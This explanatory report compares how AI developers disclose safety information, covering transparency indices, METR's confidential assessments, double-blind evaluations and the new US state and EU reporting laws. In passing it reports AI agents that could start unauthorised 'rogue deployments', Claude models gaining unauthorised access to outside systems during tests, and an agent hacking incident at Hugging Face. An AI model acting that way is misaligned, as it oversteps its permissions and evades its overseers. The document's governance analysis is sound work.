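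None of the three shows how safe a company's models are. A company that publishes alarming test results in full can earn a high score for disclosure, and one with an excellent policy may not follow it. Measuring safety requires testing the models themselves. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on one such effort, which found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

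In the transparency index, by contrast, the five developers of open-weight models averaged 50 points and the other eight averaged 35. The two projects cover different models, and the open developers' lead comes entirely from IBM and AI21 Labs. Even so, treating transparency as a sign of safety could badly mislead a buyer.

### How weights change the order

Scorers who agree on every grade can still disagree about which company ranks first. Suppose they grade two hypothetical companies out of ten on governance and on published test results.

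| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 8 | 5 |
| Test results | 3 | 7 |
| Total with equal weights | 5.5 | **6.0** |
| Total with 70% for governance and 30% for test results | **6.5** | 5.6 |

With equal weights, Company B leads by half a point. If governance counts for 70%, Company A leads by almost a full point on the same disclosures. The order flips at a governance weight of four-sevenths, or about 57%. A scorer who thinks governance is "somewhat more important" could defend a weight above or below 57%.

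Some real comparisons depend just as much on how the points are weighted. In the 2025 transparency index, Google scored 41 and Amazon scored 39. Google earned ten points that Amazon did not, and Amazon earned eight that Google did not. Giving slightly more weight to some of Amazon's eight would put Amazon ahead.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is much more robust. Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI did not, while OpenAI earned only two that Anthropic did not, one for its programme that rewards people for finding flaws and the other for its policy on keeping and deleting data. OpenAI would score higher only if those two indicators counted for more than the other 13 combined.

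The choice of indicators can matter as much as the weights. Mamirov and colleagues placed xAI among the leading companies, scoring its documentation about 80% complete, while the transparency index placed it joint last with 14 out of 100. Mamirov and colleagues give safety tests and critical risks 45% of the total score, and hardware, software and energy only 5%. But giving safety more weight in the index would not have helped xAI, because it scored zero there on risks and on safeguards built into the model. The gap must come partly from the different questions and grading rules, and partly from the documents themselves. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed material on the newer Grok 4.1, while the index covers Grok 3.

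Readers can check such differences only if the scorer publishes the individual grades. With the grades for each indicator, a hospital could double the weight of privacy and drop the indicators it does not need. The AI Safety Index publishes a grade for each of its six areas, so readers can reweight the areas but cannot undo the weights reviewers applied within each one.

### The dispute over ranking in Tokyo

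The Hiroshima reports have no official score. Ema and colleagues presented a sample ranking and draft criteria for evaluating the reports at a University of Tokyo meeting on 3 June 2025. Most of the people they had interviewed attended, as did members of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The ranking drew strong objections, but outsiders do not know whether these came mainly from companies, because the meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

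Many companies opposed any ranking that ignored differences between business models, according to the slides by Ema Lab, The University of Tokyo. Scores in the transparency index give some support to this objection. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that also serve consumers directly averaged 30. Business customers may demand more information about a model because they take on some of its risks. If so, a company's score depends partly on who its customers are.

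Companies wrote 14 reports for the transparency index in 2024 but only seven in 2025, which fits the researchers' worry that rankings discourage companies from taking part. Microsoft declined to take part in the same year that it wrote the longest Hiroshima report. But one company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. Meta wrote a report for the index but did not submit one to the OECD. Fear of a low score is a plausible reason for staying away, but probably not the only one.

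A shared questionnaire makes comparison possible, and one participant in the Tokyo research thought the framework needed some consistency to remain credible. Saeri and colleagues argue that companies should report against a fixed list of practices, so that readers can compare companies with one another and over time. They point out that such lists already exist. For example, the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute, has 72 subcategories of practice.

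Scoring can also lead companies to disclose more. Wang and colleagues had found no public evidence from 11 of 16 companies on how they protect their model weights, but 8 of 13 companies disclosed such measures in the 2025 transparency index. Wan and colleagues report that some did so because of the index. The two studies did not cover the same set of companies, but this is fairly direct evidence that scoring companies publicly on specific questions can get them to answer.

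This effect seems to have a limit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. If they are right, a ranking would raise the weakest reports to an acceptable level without giving the largest developers a reason to disclose much more.

Ema and colleagues drafted the sample ranking but came to prefer other checks on the reports. Their slides propose that AI safety institutes and international bodies help companies write accurate reports, that regulators and courts act against deceptive ones, and that journalists, academics and civil society look for false claims.

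This would deal with false reports, but it would not help a customer choose between two truthful ones. Scorers could help by grading each answer separately, grouping companies by role and publishing no total score or ranking. A bank could then compare two suppliers of customer-service assistants on the five or six answers it cared about, and a school would not be ranked below OpenAI because it had no model weights to protect. Journalists could still add up the grades and publish their own ranking, but they would have to decide how much each grade counts and justify that decision.

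## Pilots in which an outside assessor sees confidential evidence

Scorers who work from public documents cannot credit or fault a company for anything it keeps secret. Some developers have therefore begun to show confidential evidence to an outside assessor, who publishes conclusions about it. The OECD does not check the substance of the Hiroshima reports, and outside assessors could do some of that checking.

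Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for taking part. The company says it cannot publish everything behind its safety decisions, for reasons of security and commercial secrecy, so it wants evaluators to see the unpublished material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Where the evidence stays secret, the public has to trust the assessor's judgement.

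METR has tried several versions of the procedure. In October 2025 it reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. A few months later, METR tried to gather the same kinds of evidence from several companies at once.

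### One procedure for four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot. Meta had not answered the OECD's questionnaire, so a company may accept one form of scrutiny while avoiding another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March and concerns the AI agents that developers use internally, which outsiders cannot buy or test. The work had five steps:

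1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the working text a model writes before it answers).
2. Each company supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
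5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. It made small corrections and additions in response to comments, but the companies had no right to approve or block the report.

METR combined this material with public sources and its own tests. To assess capabilities, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that the agents could not make these deployments highly robust.

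The pilot assessed companies over a period, whereas a model report assesses one model, usually at its release. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it, so a report written at release would come too late or never be written. METR considers periodic assessment much more promising for risks from misalignment.

### What readers could not compare

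METR requested the same kinds of material from all four companies, so its staff were well placed to compare them. The public report gives readers little basis for doing so. METR tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety", and the report's main conclusion is about internal agents in general. An appendix contains some facts about individual companies, but only those the companies had agreed to release.

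Companies could also leave without public notice at any point before they approved non-public information for the report. Readers therefore know that four companies finished, but not whether any others started. If six had started and the two with the most worrying evidence had withdrawn, the public report on the other four would have looked just as complete. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the terms would have hidden it. METR could make withdrawals visible by naming the participants at the start, though some companies might then refuse to join.

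The companies that stayed could redact or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves. Readers can use an anonymised fact to judge the industry, but not to choose between two suppliers. METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. This rule suits an industry-wide assessment better than a comparison of companies, because a detail about one company's security might barely affect the overall conclusion and still be the main difference between that company and a rival.

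METR acknowledges that needing the companies' cooperation affected its reporting. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Any careful researcher drops claims that are hard to defend, but readers cannot judge the borderline cases here because they cannot see them.

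The evidence was also deeper for Anthropic than for the other companies. A METR researcher had spent three weeks testing safeguards from inside Anthropic, in a collaboration that an Anthropic employee had started separately, and the pilot report includes the findings. Comparing companies by their number of known weaknesses would therefore penalise Anthropic for allowing this testing.

METR had evidence that no questionnaire collects. It ran its own tests on models that were not on sale and read their reasoning, whereas version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework has a box that companies can tick for third-party red-teaming. METR says this access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. A government official would learn more about the danger of the industry's internal AI from that one judgement than from four completed questionnaires, though it would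 be almost no help to a bank choosing between Google and OpenAI.

### How withheld material changes the picture

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks of its models and gives METR a fuller private version. The public version of the August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, ending in an overall assessment of the risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the private version.

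Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

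In METR's judgement, therefore, someone who read only the public report would have thought too well of Anthropic's monitoring. Readers of the review know to lower their opinion of it, but not by how much, because the examples are still secret. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, but leaving out information for security can mislead readers as much as leaving it out to protect a company's reputation.

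Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's publication review. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers would have had only the company's own account.

A smaller omission affected a figure in the same risk report. Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with that number, but many readers would have pictured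 something well short of two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then, a level that calls for more caution.

Outside reviews can also put pressure on a company to improve its report. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, which had access to additional non-public material, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) later published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly.

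Preparing evidence for an assessor can reveal omissions even before the assessor reads it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR found a fourth incident in a set that their first search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). If Anthropic had only been answering a questionnaire, it would have reported three incidents in good faith.

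### The exercise of August to October 2026

METR's second exercise of 2026 went deeper but covered only Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ran from 12 August to 29 October and took about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices.

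The main result, which appeared on 5 November, was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

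Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The table tells readers roughly what the missing evidence concerned, though they cannot check it.

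METR's rights have differed from one piece of work to the next.

| Work | What METR saw | What the company could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February–March 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | Leave silently, or redact or anonymise its own facts; no veto over the public report |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part; it redacted nothing |
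| Exercise at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Internal data and interviews with staff | Redact non-public information, but METR could disclose this |

Under the terms announced in October, Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). The review published that month fell under the older terms because METR had agreed to it earlier.

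The number of redactions is a poor guide to a company's openness, because an assessor who sees more confidential material will usually have more to leave out. Anthropic removed nothing from a review based on a single document and a great deal from one based on eleven weeks of access. Readers should also consider what the assessor could examine.

A company can limit what an outside assessor examines by agreeing the scope in advance. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. But the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. The published account therefore describes in detail what the agents did,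 but does not explain why they were inclined to do it.

### How independent the assessor is

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence and staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who could not normally audit a person they had lived with or dated.

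The financial ties are weaker. METR runs on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. METR's *Updates* records that its supporters committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. No single developer could therefore shut METR down by withholding money. A developer could still withhold access, and METR's account of the pilot shows that this concern affected what METR wrote.

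METR publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report and described the August one as far from adequate. This suggests that METR doesn't simply approve what companies show it, although it may have made other criticisms that weren't published. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because it can only ask for documents, whereas a bank supervisor can demand them.

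Sharing secrets with an assessor also creates a risk for the developer, because they could leak. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to the most sensitive unreleased models only by codenames, even internally. Attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Each additional assessor adds to the risk of a leak, so companies have a legitimate reason to limit how many they admit.

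### What METR now proposes

In METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR sets out questions about internal AI development on which it thinks the public needs more evidence. They fall into three areas:

- *alignment*, which covers a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse problems;
- *control*, or whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them;
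- *acceleration*, meaning how much the automation of research is speeding up the growth of capabilities.

The first area would require access to material that the investigators of the Hugging Face incident did not cover. Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, wants outsiders to examine training because a tendency to deceive might appear partway through and be hidden by the end. According to MINT Research, Apollo's proposal has three levels of access: versions of the model saved during training, the training data, and records of how staff responded to warning signs.

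A fixed set of questions would make assessments of different companies more alike, but it would not determine what readers get to see. After the pilot, METR called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public. For example, every participant could agree, before the work starts, on a few facts that METR will publish under the company's name whatever it finds. These might include the models METR tested, the access METR had, the requests the company refused and the number of serious incidents the company reported. Companies would probably resist publishing the number of incidents, because the company that searches hardest for them may report the most.

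Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is a more basic obstacle, which is that companies do not make "structured, standardized claims" about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's August report is at least structured, but its claims use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", and other developers do not have to make the same claims. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Two honest assessors could read the same confidential file and disagree, and if most of the file is secret, nobody else can tell who has the better argument.

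### A test that hides each side's secrets

Another pilot addressed the narrower problem of keeping both the test questions and the model's weights secret during an evaluation. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's own service normally has to reveal the questions, and a developer that hands over the weights risks losing its most valuable secret. Google DeepMind (2026) announced on 27 August that it had worked on a "double-blind" evaluation, in which neither side sees the other's material. Its partners included the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which develops methods for auditing AI companies.

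AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive Google model, with unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a set of safety benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a separate test with its own prompts, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, which supplied the software.

Both sides first approved the code that would run. The encrypted prompts and model weights then entered a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The enclave ran the test, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the model's answers. MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The partners published the method but no safety score.

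The protection was incomplete. AVERI could not inspect some of Google's code, which remained proprietary, and had accepted this limit before the test. Google's services also helped verify that the enclave was running the approved code, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, and the partners found legal agreements and code review much more expensive. AVERI took no payment, though it accepts free use of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind.

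This method could help with comparison more directly than METR's pilot. Google could not have trained the model on prompts it had never seen, and an evaluator could give models from several companies the same hidden prompts, with the same number of attempts and the same grading. Such a test would cover only how a model responds to prompts, not incidents inside the company or who can stop a release. Readers would also need to see the results. The parties decide before the test who will receive them, so a developer and an evaluator could agree to publish the score whether it is good or bad.

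## What legal reporting duties change

The largest developers now have to publish some safety information by law. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies may choose another way, and following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start enforcing the duties on 2 August 2026.

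The three state laws are very similar. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect the same day, but its requirements for safety frameworks and audits start a year later. All three cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million ("large developers" in the table).

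| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports on safety | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Large developers; smaller ones publish basic facts about each model | As in California | As in California |
| What is public | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Safety framework; a report on each new model, with a summary of tests for catastrophic risk | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
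| What officials receive | Full model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Critical incidents within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; registration | As in New York |
| Which officials | The EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; also the attorney general for incidents |
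| Format of safety information | Detailed list of contents, no set layout | No set form | No set form | Summaries must be machine-readable |
| Who checks | AI Office; outside evaluators, with exceptions | Attorney general can sue | Attorney general can sue | Attorney general can sue; yearly independent audit from 2028 |

### Publishing, and publishing in a set form

Legislators in California and New York both wrote that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective" information, because not all developers were reporting consistently. California's SB 53 makes reporting mandatory but does little to standardise it. For each new model, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its safety framework. It can include these summaries in the model report it would have published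 anyway. The law does not prescribe tests, or require the developer to state how many attempts the model had or whether the model's safeguards were on.

Suppose one company reports that six specialists spent two weeks trying to get help with biological weapons from its model, and that the model stayed below the company's threshold. Another reports scores on three benchmarks and concludes that its model also stayed below its own threshold. Both companies may have complied with SB 53, but a reader could not tell which model is more dangerous, especially since each company sets its own threshold.

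Illinois goes slightly further by requiring the summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This saves researchers from copying figures by hand. But the law does not specify common field names or units, so two companies could both report a "success rate" for attacks, one measured after a single attempt and the other after ten. Software would compare the two figures without flagging the difference.

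The standard forms that exist mostly cover simpler matters. In New York, large developers must register on a form prescribed by the state office, but they only have to provide names, addresses, owners and contacts. The AI Act's requirement for a public summary of training data is more useful to outsiders, because companies usually disclose little about this subject and must follow an official template. The EU code also contains a Model Documentation Form, but companies don't have to use it, and its contents are for the AI Office and businesses that build on the model.

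New York's office could standardise more, because it has the power to add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. For instance, it could require every summary to state the model version, the number of attempts and the human baseline. However, the office is very new. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time hire in September.

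### Reports published since SB 53 took effect

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's on GPT-6 Astra both appeared in 2026, after SB 53 took effect. Their prompt injection tests still used different attacks, numbers of attempts and safeguards, so reports can remain hard to compare under the law. But this is weak evidence about whether the law has made reports more uniform, because SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk and most prompt injection falls outside that category.

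A better test would use the same criteria to score each developer's reports from before and after January 2026. Reed and colleagues' scores for three 2025 reports could serve as a baseline for reporting on chemical and biological tests. Even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to California's SB 53 alone, because the EU's duties began five months before it took effect.

### What compulsion adds

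The laws do more to change who reports and what happens if a report is false. Meta and xAI could ignore the Hiroshima questionnaire, but a developer that meets the thresholds in a state law must report. Weaker companies can therefore no longer opt out, although they can still write vague reports.

In California, a large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which is only 0.2% of the revenue at which a company counts as large. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. Under the Hiroshima framework, the worst penalty is removal from a web page. Whistleblower protection may matter more than the fines, since staff who assess these risks can tell the attorney general if a published claim is untrue.

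Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Voluntary reports often lack such an explanation.

The penalties also give companies a reason to promise less. In all three states, a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own safety framework, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. New York discourages vagueness by requiring companies to describe their practices "in detail", but a court may have to decide how much detail that means. The laws also exempt false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

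None of the four instruments sets a common limit on risk. The states' shared definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But companies decide which model capabilities would make such an incident too likely. Signatories of the EU code likewise write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

Governments are still adding voluntary pledges as these laws come into force. On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits.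 The state laws do set deadlines for reporting incidents.

The laws also cover far fewer companies than the Hiroshima framework. The experts who drafted the EU code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. A small firm that builds a bank's customer-service assistant on someone else's model would normally fall outside the state laws, though the bank may need that firm's information most. Even a leading developer could avoid the duties for a particular model if better training methods kept the computation used to train it below 10^26 operations. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

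### What officials and auditors can compare

The EU code requires much more detail about tests than the state laws do, but most of that detail goes only to the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must explain how they ran and scored each relevant test, how they drew out the model's full ability and, where possible, how people performed on the same test. They must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Random samples are harder to manipulate than examples the company chooses.

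These requirements resemble those of the STREAM standard. The AI Office also learns when the company's case for releasing the model would no longer hold. It receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Its staff could therefore compare two developers' tests far better than a customer could, even without a set layout for the reports.

In the United States, reports of critical incidents and of risks from internal use are confidential. The states will publish yearly reports with anonymised totals, starting with California's in 2027. The three laws define a critical safety incident in almost the same words, so the totals should be fairly consistent across states. But readers will not be able to use them to compare companies, and anyone who adds up the three totals may count the same incident three times.

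From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit of whether a large developer complies with the law's reporting and framework requirements. No other instrument in the table requires this. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, whereas ticking a box anonymously is enough for the Hiroshima attestation.

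This arrangement is firmer than METR's voluntary assessments, which depend on each company's consent to access. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The audit checks compliance, so a company could pass by following a weak safety framework. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions, and the law guarantees state officials only the redacted version.

California's legislators also considered independent audits, which were due to start in 2030. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists their removal among the changes made to SB 53 to address opposition. The final law relies more on whistleblowers and the attorney general. New York's attorney general is preparing for a similar role and announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

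### Reporting once for several purposes

A developer could in principle collect its evidence once and use it in reports to the AI Office, three states and the OECD. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026), an article on the OECD's website that does not represent the OECD's official view, describes this as a major attraction of version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework. It reports a mapping by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which found that 80% of the framework's questions concern matters covered by the AI Act or the EU code. Of those questions, 58% align strongly or partly with the EU requirements.

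The second percentage applies only to the overlapping questions, so about 46% of all the questions align at least partly. Another 34% overlap with an EU requirement but align less closely, and 20% have no EU counterpart. A question that aligns partly could still need a good deal of new writing.

The two texts differ most in purpose. A Hiroshima report is public and describes a whole organisation, which may deploy AI without developing it. The code's safety chapter is for providers of the most advanced models and covers each model's risks and test results. The Hiroshima form has no set fields for these. The Hiroshima framework also has a section on advancing human and global interests, while none of the code's twelve commitments is about using AI for such purposes.

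Companies can therefore reuse evidence more easily than finished text. A record of who tested a model, and for how long, could support every report. But companies still have to remove secrets from the public versions, summarise the results for the states and turn facts about one model into an account of the company. A firm with no EU duties may have no file to reuse.

The American laws reduce duplication in public reporting. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three laws "substantially harmonized". A single model report could probably satisfy all of them if it included the machine-readable summaries that Illinois wants. Bommasani and colleagues had urged states to seek this kind of harmony to limit the burden on developers.

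Incident reports are harder to combine. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, a signatory of the EU code would have to tell the AI Office within five days. The theft alone would not count as a critical safety incident in any of the three states, because their definitions require death or bodily injury. If the theft led to an injury, the company would have 72 hours to report it in New York and Illinois, and 15 days in California.

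All three states have provisions for accepting a suitable federal incident report in place of a state one. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states also share the confidential safety reports they receive, using an existing platform for financial regulators. This would give more officials access to the reports but would not give the public any more information.

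### The precedent of climate reporting

Climate reporting also began as voluntary and hard to compare. Saeri and colleagues recount that companies described their emissions and climate risks in inconsistent formats and language until a task force issued common recommendations in 2017. The reports that followed gave researchers and regulators a shared vocabulary, and standard-setters later built the recommendations into international standards that some governments made mandatory.

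California, however, made reporting compulsory for frontier AI developers before there was an agreed way to describe a test or an incident in public. The Hiroshima framework could still supply some of the terms.

Saeri and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Downar and colleagues of a British rule that required publicly listed companies to disclose their emissions every year. Companies under the rule reduced their emissions by about 8% compared with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. The rule dates from 2013, four years before the common recommendations, so the result is evidence for compulsory reporting rather than for that framework. It suggests that a duty to disclose can change what companies do, even if the law doesn't require them to pollute less.

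A similar study of frontier AI developers would be difficult because researchers would have few unaffected companies to compare them with. The British companies had many peers that were not subject to the rule, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and most of them operate in the same regulated markets.

Emissions also have an agreed unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne has the same effect on the climate whichever company releases it, so readers can add up tonnes and compare them from year to year. AI risk has no such unit, so a 3% success rate for attacks on one model cannot be added to a 1% rate on another, and neither figure measures the harm that could follow. Saeri and colleagues note that many AI risks have not yet materialised, so there are no base rates for them, and that the systems change too quickly for past incidents to be a reliable guide.

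Regulators could instead standardise how companies report narrower facts, such as a model's score on the same test under the same conditions. These facts would be comparable, though no single score could represent a company's overall risk. Counting critical safety incidents would be simpler, since the three states already share a definition. But the threshold is so high that most companies would probably report zero in most years, so the counts would rarely distinguish careful companies from lucky ones.
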